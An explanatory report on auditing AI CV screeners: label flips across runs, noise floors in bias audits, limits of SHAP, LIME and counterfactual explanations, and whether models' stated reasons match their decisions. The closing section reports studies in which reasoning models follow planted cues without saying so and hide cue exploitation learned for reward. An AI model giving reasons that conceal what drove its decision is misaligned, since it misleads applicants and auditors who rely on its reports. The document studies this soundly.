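A CV's usual label is the one it received most often in the seven runs. In an average run, GPT-6 Luna gave about 32 of the 572 applicants a label other than their usual one, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so for about 10. More applicants were affected at least once across all seven runs. About 224 of GPT-6 Luna's 4,004 labels (5.6%) were unusual, and each affected CV could have received one to three of them, since four would be a majority. Between about 75 and 224 applicants, or 13% to 39%, therefore got an unusual label at least once.

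This measure differs from the chance that two runs disagree. By the same arithmetic, 5.6% corresponds to a disagreement rate between 7.5% and 11.2%, depending on how the flips are spread over the CVs. For the same model, Suzuki found rates of 10.3% through OpenAI's API and 13.7% through Azure. The rates are fairly similar, given that one task involved CVs and the other involved medical devices and a different set of labels.

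The shortlist figures are much higher. Ul Haq and colleagues averaged each CV's score over the seven runs and took the top five for each job as a reference list. They then counted how many of those five were missing from each run's top five. On average, a GPT-6 Luna run left out about 1.5 of the five, and a GPT-6.1 Sol run left out about 0.9.

An employer who interviews the top five would see more variation than the label flips suggest. A CV's label depends only on its own score, but its place on a shortlist also depends on the other CVs' scores, so an applicant can lose her place because a competitor's score went up on that run. Ties add to the variation, and they are common because the two GPT models choose whole levels on each criterion.

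JEV's consistency apparently did not make it much less accurate. On a separate dataset with known labels, the chance that a suitable CV outscored an unsuitable one was 63% for JEV, 65% for GPT-6 Luna and 64% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It was only 52% for Laya, barely better than chance, even though Laya gave identical answers every time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) provides some supporting evidence of consistency from another task, judging which of two AI-written answers is better. Five hosted decision models returned the same verdict on 96% to 100% of 50 repeated requests.

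The CVs come from one dataset, with a single job description per occupation. Because the cut-off of 50 was arbitrary, Ul Haq and colleagues recalculated the flips at every whole-number cut-off from 5 to 95. GPT-6 Luna had the highest flip rate at every cut-off, with a peak of 6.0%.

Evidence from law is similar. Ul Haq and colleagues report that a 2026 comparison of models on legal documents, by Zhang and colleagues, found that stable overall scores can hide variation in individual decisions. In medicine, some repeat-run experiments measure exam answers or similarity in meaning rather than decisions about patients. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, at IBM Research, asked openly available models medical exam questions ten times each. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses questions about H5N1 bird flu and scores how similar the answers are in meaning.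 Similarity in meaning is a poor substitute for agreement on a decision, because two long answers can share nearly all their content and still end in opposite recommendations.

### Bias tests and the noise floor

A common way to test a CV screener for bias is to change one detail, such as the name, and see whether the result changes. If the system can give different results for the same CV, some results will change even when the detail has no effect. The amount of change when identical inputs are run again is called the noise floor, and an auditor needs to know it before attributing a change to the name.

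Ul Haq and colleagues added one line to each CV that stated a gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or gave a name suggesting one. When the line identified the applicant as Asian, half of the CVs that GPT-6 Luna had originally shortlisted fell out of the top five. A line identifying the applicant as White removed 38.9%, and shortlists disagreed by 29.6% even with no line added, so the Asian figure alone would overstate any discrimination. The 11 shortlists have only 55 places in total, so the gap between the Asian and White figures is about six CVs.

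For GPT-6.1 Sol, the added lines removed between 3.7% and 14.8% of the shortlisted CVs, less than its noise floor of 18.3%. The effect can be smaller than the noise floor because the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In the bias test, the researchers re-scored one CV at a time and kept the other scores fixed, while every score could change in the repeated runs. Re-scoring one unchanged CV at a time, with the other scores fixed, would give a more comparable noise floor.

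Noise can also hide a real bias. GPT-6 Luna's score for an unchanged CV has a standard deviation of 4.11 points. From noise alone, the difference between two versions of a CV has a standard deviation of about 5.8 points (4.11 × √2). The average difference over 572 CVs has a standard error of about 0.24 points (5.8 / √572), so an average bias of less than about 0.5 points, or two standard errors, would be hard to detect. For JEV, the same calculation gives about 0.06 points.

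The published results fit this calculation. Describing applicants as female rather than male raised scores by an average of 0.12 points for JEV, which was statistically significant, and 0.33 points for GPT-6 Luna, which was not. An auditor who looked only at statistical significance would conclude that JEV has a gender bias and GPT-6 Luna doesn't, although GPT-6 Luna's estimated effect is larger. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not mean there is no bias. More runs per CV would reduce the noise and allow a fairer comparison.

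By contrast, Laya's noise floor is zero, meaning its decisions don't change unless the input does. Any change after an edit is therefore a response to the edit. Almost any added line pushed candidates down the ranking, and between 11.8% and 23.5% of the shortlisted CVs dropped out. White-sounding names alone removed 18.6%. Most of this seems to be a reaction to having an extra line at all, so an audit must compare the effect of each group's line with that of the reference group's line.

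The problem also occurs outside hiring. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) repeatedly asked six models the same multiple-choice questions about race, gender and social status. The answers, including those that matched a stereotype, varied between runs, so a single run can mislead here too.

### Does the hour or the day matter?

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested whether the performance of one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o varied with the time of day or the day of the week. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent it the same physics problem ten times every three hours, at temperature 1. The problem, about batteries and light bulbs, had four answer options, each worth a quarter of the marks if the model correctly selected it or left it out. The 6,930 answers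 had an average score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260. Scores showed no significant upward or downward trend over the three months.

The researchers averaged each batch of ten answers and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. To decide which waves stood out, they shuffled the order of the averages 1,000 times and, for each frequency, found the strength that only 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. Six waves exceeded this threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages.

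None of the six peaks has a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces waves at 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day, or periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21.0-hour peak fits well, but the 30.9-hour peak fits less well, a difference the researchers attribute to the limited resolution of the analysis. They explain the shorter periods as combinations of the weekly wave with faster components of the daily rhythm. Because so many combinations are possible, this explanation could fit many different sets of peaks.

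The statistical case is also weak. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies at a 5% threshold, so about four would pass by chance even in a series with no rhythm. The paper describes no correction for testing so many frequencies. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass by chance about a quarter of the time. The 20.3% also includes only waves that the researchers selected for being strong, which tends to exaggerate their contribution.

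The paper's own numbers also make a rhythm that explains a fifth of the variance unlikely, though a weaker one could still exist. If GPT-4o's performance had never changed, averages of ten answers would still vary because of sampling, with a variance of about 0.0068 (0.260² / 10). The strengths of the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total, the averages had a variance of about 0.0069, close to what sampling alone predicts. A real rhythm of the reported size should have raised the variance to about 0.0080.

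Even taken at face value, the rhythm would affect a single decision far less than the random draw on each run, because the six waves account for about 2% of the variance of individual answers (0.00139 / 0.0676).

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest a switch to compressed models at busy times as one possible explanation, but they have no data on server load. They propose repeating the experiment with other providers and with locally hosted models, where a rhythm caused by server load should weaken or disappear. Their data come from one question and one model, released in 2024. The earlier studies they cite, including a radiology experiment with monthly tests, found changes in performance over weeks or months but didn't test for a daily or weekly cycle.

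The advice to spread measurements over at least a full week is still sensible. It adds little work for an auditor, and anyone who ran all the tests in one session would have missed the Gemini 3.8 Flash labels that changed overnight.

### What sets the rate

A system's flip rate depends heavily on the share of borderline cases it is given. Ul Haq and colleagues found the most flips at cut-offs where many CVs had similar scores. If GPT-6 Luna's scores for a CV follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 4.11 points, a CV that averages 52 falls below the cut-off of 50 on about 31% of runs, compared with about 0.2% for a CV that averages 62. The overall flip rate of 5.6% therefore combines many applicants who face almost no risk of a flip with a few whose chances of passing are close to even.

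How often an output changes also depends on its form. In Suzuki's experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash, accessed through Google's Agent Platform, changed some of its text on 61 of the 70 prompts on the first day but changed its label on only one. A free-text assessment can vary in many more ways than a choice between three labels.

Suzuki set reasoning to the lowest level on the eight deployments that allowed it, and the number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them, even though a model's written reasoning can itself tip its label. For GPT-6 Luna, the number rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI's API and from 18 to 43 through Azure. Failed calls may explain part of that rise, because 53 of the model's 1,400 calls returned no readable answer. Reasoning may sometimes lead different texts to the same conclusion, but the experiment did not test why labels changed more often with less reasoning.

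How a provider serves a model can affect how often its output changes, even when the model and settings are the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 without reasoning on Anthropic's own API and on Amazon Bedrock. Its cited passages changed on 11 prompts through Anthropic's API and on one through Bedrock, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). Its labels changed on four prompts through Anthropic's API and on none through Bedrock, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

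Suzuki isolated one such factor on a private server running Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights. When eight senders submitted prompts at once with batch invariance off, the label changed on 5 of the 70 prompts and the full output changed on 58. With batch invariance on and everything else the same, neither changed on any prompt. An employer who moves a screener to another service should therefore measure its flip rate again, even if the model's name and version stay the same.

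## Can varying the inputs explain a decision?

A rejected applicant usually wants a reason, which a flip rate doesn't provide. An auditor with black-box access can look for one by changing parts of the CV and seeing how the output changes. Counterfactual explanations, LIME and SHAP all work this way.

### Counterfactuals, LIME and SHAP

Suppose an auditor varies two features (parts of the input) of the applicant's CV, her work experience and her degree, and measures the chance of FIT for each version:

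| Version of the CV | Chance of FIT |
|---|---|
| Neither experience nor degree | 0.20 |
| Degree only | 0.30 |
| Experience only | 0.50 |
| Both (the real CV) | 0.55 |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "with two more years' experience, you would have passed". It is usually defined, as in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), as the input closest to the original that flips the output. It is easy to act on because it includes only what the applicant would have to change, but it doesn't show how much anything else in the CV counted.

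LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one case with a simpler model. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes how LIME creates many altered versions of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a readable model to the results, such as a small decision tree or a weighted sum. If LIME gave the four versions of the CV equal weight, the best-fitting sum would be 0.2125, plus 0.275 for experience, plus 0.075 for the degree. That sum predicts 0.5625 for the real CV, which is slightly too high because no such sum fits all four versions exactly. LIME normally gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. If it ignored the version with neither feature, experience would count for 0.25 and the degree for 0.05.

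SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the contribution of feature i as:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The formula averages this change over every order in which the features could be added.

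Two features can be added in only two orders. Experience raises the chance by 0.30 if it is added first (0.20 to 0.50) and by 0.25 if it is added after the degree (0.30 to 0.55), so its credit is the average, 0.275. The degree raises the chance by 0.10 or 0.05, so its credit is 0.075. The two credits add up to 0.35, the full difference between 0.20 and 0.55. An auditor who removed one feature at a time from the real CV would credit experience with 0.25 and the degree with 0.05, leaving 0.05 of the difference unexplained.

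Shapley's formula has four properties: the contributions add up to the total, features with identical effects receive equal amounts, a feature with no effect receives zero, and when two models are added together, each feature's contributions are added too. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that no other formula has all four. Calculating the contributions exactly can take a lot of computing time, because every extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so SHAP software usually estimates the contributions from a sample.

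### Explaining a probability and explaining a label

The two Shapley values explain why the CV's chance of FIT is 0.55. As long as the system stays the same, that chance and its explanation are the same on the day the CV passes and the day it fails. The applicant can learn from the explanation that her case was close because her experience raised the chance from 0.20 to about even and her degree added a little.

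The label may have been NOT FIT today only because of the random draw or the rounding, in which case the inputs can't explain it. Both features raised her chance of passing, so a rejection letter based on these values would list two points in her favour.

The usual definition of a counterfactual, the closest input that would change the decision, also fails when decisions vary by chance. The closest input that could turn NOT FIT into FIT is the same CV, which passes on 55% of runs. A sensible counterfactual for this system has to describe a probability, for example "with two more years' experience, your chance of passing would have been 82% instead of 55%".

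If the software stored its random numbers, an auditor could change the input and rerun the decision with the same numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this with a sampling method that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as an ordinary draw. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea. Of every 100 runs on the real CV, 45 end in NOT FIT. If two more years on the CV raised the chance of FIT to 0.82, then with the same random numbers 27 of those 45 runs would end in FIT and 18 would still end in NOT FIT. The auditor could use the stored numbers to tell which group the applicant's run belonged to. Without them, the auditor can only say there is a 60% probability that two more years would have changed the result.

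Explaining a score can also mislead when the decision involves no chance. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) constructs a model in which one feature raises the score only if the score has already passed the threshold. SHAP attributes a large share of the score to that feature, although the feature never affects a decision.

One remedy is to apply Shapley's formula to the label itself, counting FIT as 1 and NOT FIT as 0, but the explanation then depends on how the software breaks a tie in a CV that nobody submitted. At temperature 0, the real CV gets 1, while the versions with the degree only or with neither feature get 0. For the version with experience only, FIT and NOT FIT are exactly tied. If the software resolves the tie as FIT, experience receives all the credit and the degree none. If it resolves the tie as NOT FIT, each receives half. The real CV is labelled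 FIT in both cases.

### Calculating the values from random answers

An auditor who sees only labels has to estimate the probabilities in the table. The formula uses the output for each combination of features several times. Naudot and colleagues show that if the software queries the model afresh each time, the answers can differ and the contributions may no longer add up. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the sum and reduces the number of queries, but it can also make the system look less random than it is.

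In the CV case, suppose the software runs each version once and stores the label. There is about a 13% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.45) that the version with only her experience is labelled FIT and the other three are labelled NOT FIT. The formula then gives experience +0.5 and the degree −0.5. These values add up as they should, but they make it look as if her degree counted heavily against her, when it slightly raised her chance of being labelled FIT.

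Averaging over many runs solves most of this problem. With 100 runs of each version, both Shapley values have a standard error of about 0.047, so even 400 runs in total could not reliably distinguish the degree's 0.075 from zero. With 1,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.015. Asking the model how confident it is would not replace these runs because, as *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) points out, the probability a model states differs from the probabilities of its tokens.

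### What does "without experience" mean?

The 0.20 in the table is the baseline against which the method measures everything else, and it depends on how the auditor removes a feature. Deleting the employment section leaves an odd kind of document that the model may rarely have processed. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes another approach, which fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results.

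A baseline can also be a real or typical person. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining credit refusals. The procedure groups related features into factors, compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, and lists the factors with the largest Shapley contributions.

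The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. Suppose the screener's reference candidate has the same degree as the applicant but more experience, and a 0.80 chance of FIT. The applicant's experience then receives −0.25 and her degree receives zero. Compared with a CV that had neither feature, the same experience received +0.275. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with a successful candidate shows where she fell short. She can't interpret either figure unless the explanation includes its baseline.

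### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods contradict one another. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model also conflict. Comprehensiveness, a common test, deletes the features an explanation names and rates the explanation higher the more the model's score falls. Sufficiency, another common test, keeps only those features and rates the explanation higher the less the score falls.

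The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a different CV mentions a required licence twice, lists a relevant job title, and has a 0.55 chance of FIT. Deleting one mention of the licence doesn't change that chance, because the other mention remains, while deleting the job title lowers it to 0.35. The job title therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness. But the chance is 0.35 if the CV is cut down to one mention of the licence and 0.25 if it is cut down to the job title, so the licence scores higher on sufficiency.

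Shanklin and colleagues conclude that each test checks a different claim about the model, and that the purpose of the explanation should determine which claim matters. This is convincing for the licence example, where an applicant who wants to know what she can't lose without hurting her application needs the first test, while someone checking whether the licence alone has much effect on the decision needs the second.

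Agreement between methods isn't good evidence either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and two other methods on features inside one model. In one part of the experiment, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but poorly matched what happened when the researchers changed the features directly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), by critics of SHAP, constructs models for which even exact SHAP scores mislead, and argues that the software's approximations make the problem worse.

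### The impossibility theorems

A positive SHAP value doesn't show that more of the feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way. Suppose experience is the only feature and the baseline is zero years. Two models both give a 0.20 chance of FIT at zero years and 0.50 at the applicant's three years. At four years, the first model gives 0.60 and the second 0.40. Experience gets a SHAP value of 0.30 in both models, but another year would raise her chance in the first and lower it in the second.

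Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is also linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, meet both requirements.
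- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside that small range. The researchers say the proof also extends to features with enough separate values.
- The model could be any of a rich class, which includes models with the local behaviour in question and simple straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

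Under these conditions, the class contains a model for every combination of local behaviour and attribution value. A rule that uses only the attribution therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing. For example, if a rule has at least an 80% chance of detecting a response to a feature in every model that responds to it, the rule must also raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some model that doesn't.

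The theorem is about guarantees across all models in the class, so it doesn't show that every SHAP value is misleading. It doesn't cover the table of four CVs, where each feature is either present or absent and the auditor has measured every combination. It also doesn't rule out other methods. The gradient, or slope of the output at a given point, is reliable for sufficiently small changes in a feature, and most methods describe a linear model correctly.

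To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all tests. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. These experiments are from 2022 and involved no language models, so they show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how large it is in a current CV screener. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for very simple functions with correlated features, and proposes assigning credit to groups of features instead.

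Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model many times. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, the auditor can detect such a response over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, using about 20,000 queries. For a single feature, their formula gives only five queries. These figures assume that the model returns an exact number each time, so an auditor would have to run each query many times on a system that returns random labels.

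### Advice that lapses

A counterfactual explanation describes one version of a system, but applicants tend to read it as a promise. An applicant who hears that two more years' experience would give her a 0.82 chance may find a different model when she returns two years later. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that updating a model after its data shifted could invalidate such advice. The problem is still open, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods intended to produce counterfactuals that stay valid after retraining.

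Applicants who follow an explanation's advice can help make it obsolete. Suppose a screener gives higher scores to people with a cheap online certificate, and rejected applicants are told so. If many of them get the certificate without becoming better at the job, it stops predicting performance, and a retrained screener may give it no weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) warns that applicants may still be rejected for this kind of reason after doing what the explanation recommended, and advises organisations against relying on standard counterfactuals. Advice aimed at making applicants better at the job remains valid under a broader range of conditions.

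### Explanations from a remote provider

So far, the auditor has done the calculations, but an applicant normally gets an explanation from the employer, which has an interest in looking fair. Le Merrer and Trédan compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was because of their shoes. Each person can check that they were wearing those shoes and didn't get in, but that doesn't show that the shoes were the reason.

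A company can automate lying about why it made a decision. It first decides on an application using a model that relies on a forbidden feature, such as age. It then finds a second model that uses only permitted features and gives the same decision for that applicant, and sends her an accurate explanation of the second model. Such substitutes are easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted features agree with any given decision. The applicant can't detect the switch from a single explanation, because an honest company might have sent her the same one.

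Comparing many cases can reveal that a system uses features it isn't permitted to use. If two people have identical permitted features but receive different labels, no rule based on those features alone can account for both decisions. To test how hard such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan used 30 neural networks trained on German credit data, which described 1,000 customers by 24 features. When they replaced four of a customer's features (employment, sex and status, age, and foreigner status) with another customer's, the label changed in 4.25% of tests. At that rate, about 106 independent pairs would give a 99% chance of finding at least one conflict. Changing only sex and status altered the label in 0.27% of tests, so the same chance would require about 1,700 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan's own estimates are higher, at 160 and 2,555 pairs.

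Their argument depends on the system always giving the same label for the same input. The constructed CV system can give different labels to the same CV, so a single conflicting pair proves nothing about it, and a dishonest provider can easily blame the conflict on chance. The auditor has to run each version many times and compare how often each one passes.

Auditors can also pool explanations from many people and test each one against the decisions other people received. An explanation that gives a simple rule for applicants like this one should also predict the decisions for similar applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that the number of cases this check needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population each explanation covers. With many features, that share can be tiny. In an artificial example with 20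 features, any linear explanation that is wrong for less than a sixth of the cases it covers applies to at most one case in about 1.16 billion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are honest, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. The result covers LIME and similar methods but not SHAP, which doesn't define a region where its explanation applies. For data with few features, they accept that some explanations can be both useful and checkable. They also note earlier research showing that providers can manipulate explanation tools to produce the explanations they want.

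Some checks require less trust in the provider. *ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography to prove that a company calculated a LIME-type explanation correctly from its confidential model. This would prevent the company from substituting another model when it produces the explanation, but a correctly calculated explanation can still misrepresent how the model makes decisions. An auditor can also test factors that the explanation leaves out. In experiments with five language models, *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found evidence that choosing a few of the checks independently of the stated factors removes the incentive to hide a factor, without increasing the total number of checks.

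### Finding errors and testing hypotheses

Defenders of these methods can reply that a tool can be useful without giving a complete explanation, and recent work offers some support. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applied Shapley values to language models' predictions about financial text and found that they measured reasonably well how much each feature mattered, although they took a lot of computation. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) used Shapley values to separate the effects of different pieces of economic information on a model's answers about inflation. In both cases the researchers had specific questions and could choose the features in advance.

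Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, linked wrong answers to specific regions of individual training images. They found harmful training examples and misleading visual cues that conventional methods had missed. Their method suits a developer better than an outside auditor because it requires the training data.

A highlighted feature still needs a separate test. In 2019, researchers noticed that an explanation method had highlighted a photographer's watermark in a task of telling horses from cars, and the watermark was indeed associated with one of the classes. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that such successes led people to put too much trust in these methods, whose highlighting depends more on what stands out in an input than on what is informative for the task. On that view, the watermark was a useful lead, which researchers could confirm by removing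 the watermark and checking whether the answer changes.

The same approach works for the applicant who suspects that the gap in her employment history counted against her. The auditor can make a copy of her CV, changing only the dates to close the gap, and run each version 400 times. The difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 0.035, so the test would probably detect the effect if closing the gap raised her chance of passing from 0.55 to 0.65. To find out whether the screener penalises gaps in general, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison on many other CVs.

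## Are the reasons a model gives the reasons it acted on?

Editing a CV and running it through the model again can show which details change the chance of a FIT label, but this takes hundreds of runs. A language model can also give reasons for its label in plain English with almost no extra computation, and an employer can paste them into a rejection letter. But those reasons may have little to do with what produced the label.

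### Justifications, reasoning text and summaries

An auditor who asks for a model's reasons may receive any of the following:

- A justification, which the model writes after the decision. If the screener answers "NOT FIT, because of the gap in her employment history", the software had already drawn the label when the model wrote "because", so nothing in the justification can have affected the label.
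- Reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, which the model writes before the decision. The label depends on all the text that precedes it, so reasoning text can affect the label, but it doesn't have to.
- A summary, which the provider supplies in place of the reasoning text. The label did not depend on the summary, which may leave out the very phrase that tipped the decision.

Any service will return a justification, because it is part of the answer, but reasoning text is harder to get. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. It graded all three "partial" on giving outsiders access to raw reasoning text and details of the model's architecture. One typical reason for that grade is that a company provides summaries instead of the full text.

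The companies have reason to withhold the reasoning text, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers gave raw reasoning text to METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind says it may do the same where a specific assurance purpose justifies it. But an employer who rents a screener from one of these companies will probably have only summaries to log. Services that host models with downloadable weights often return the full reasoning text, and most of the recent experiments use such models.

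Even the raw text of a model's reasoning can be hard to follow. When OpenAI published excerpts of its agents' reasoning in a report on misaligned behaviour, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to them.

### Planting a cue

The standard test of whether reasoning text is faithful goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning text should mention it.

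In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning text before they answer. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice exam questions. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning text tended to be longer when the model left out the cue than when it mentioned it, so length is not evidence of honesty. When further training led a model to exploit such cues for reward, it mentioned them in its reasoning text less than 2% of the time.

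Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six categories of cue, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning text acknowledged relying on the cue. The reasoning text did so for 69.7% of the 10,276 switched answers, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% for a cue that presented the answer as taken from the answer key without authorisation, 53.9% for one that attributed it to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% for one that attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation.

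These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A different scoring method, which looked for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, raised Young's average from 69.7% to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%.

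Chance also affects the scores. Young ran each question once without a cue and once with each cue, at temperature 0, where hosted models' answers can still vary. The earlier-conversation cue produced 650 switches in 5,976 runs. If 2% of those runs had switched to the cued answer by chance, the cue would not have caused about 120 of the 650 switches, and reasoning text that left it out would have been accurate in those cases.

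The problem is worse for the CV screener. Suppose a note that the hiring manager dislikes the applicant cuts her chance of FIT from 0.55 to 0.25. Out of 100 runs, the screener would then reject her 75 times with the note and 45 times without it. The note accounts for only 30 of the 75 rejections, so reasoning text that mentions it in 40% of them could be faithful. An auditor using a cue test on such a system has to measure the rejection rate with and without the cue before judging how often the text should mention it.

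Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer that a user would see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 switched answers from 12 such models. The cue was mentioned only in the reasoning text in 55.4% of these cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An employer who stores only the final answers would therefore lose most of the evidence that a cue had influenced them.

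In real systems, cues often reach the model less directly than through the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The cue was a person's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook. They put it in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, and either stated it outright or left the model to infer it from material such as emails. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted those where the reasoning text stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the preference.

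On all 15 models, the reasoning text stated the decision to follow a cue less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning text also stated the decision less often on every model when the cue was implicit. Some answers followed a cue without acknowledging it, and the rate differed between tool and user-message cues. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed that difference on seven models but widened it on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning text acknowledged cues in the user's message less often. A CV screener that retrieves recruiters' emails or notes on the applicant gets its cues through a tool, where these models' reasoning text was less likely to disclose the decision to follow them.

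Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to score how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. With the reasoning text included, an answer that followed the cue scored higher than one that didn't 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the reasoning text raised this rate by only one to two percentage points for cues in the user's message and had no detectable effect for cues from a tool.

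Most of this evidence comes from models with downloadable weights. For the leading commercial models, outsiders depend largely on the developers' own tests. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its latest evaluations, though less in the more powerful models.

### Changing the reasoning text

A model can mention a factor without relying on it. Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning text by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way by cutting the reasoning short, rewording it and inserting mistakes. According to Young, they found that the answer's dependence on the text varied substantially from task to task.

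*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test of faithfulness that an auditor could adapt. The model edits its own explanation as little as possible to make it support a different label. In a new session, the model classifies the same input, given the edited explanation. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to the new label.

Suppose the applicant's screener writes its reasoning before giving a label, and the log of her rejection contains the phrase "limited experience". The auditor places the logged reasoning before "Label:" and runs the screener 100 times, then changes the phrase to "relevant experience" and runs it another 100 times. If the screener returns FIT in about 2 runs with "limited" and about 99 with "relevant", that one word nearly determined her label. If it returns FIT in about 55 runs with either word, the label did not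 depend on the phrase.

Unlike editing the CV, this test examines the run that rejected her. It requires the raw reasoning text and a service that lets the caller supply that text. A summary won't work, because the model didn't use the summary to reach the label. The test also doesn't show why the model wrote "limited", which may have been a random draw.

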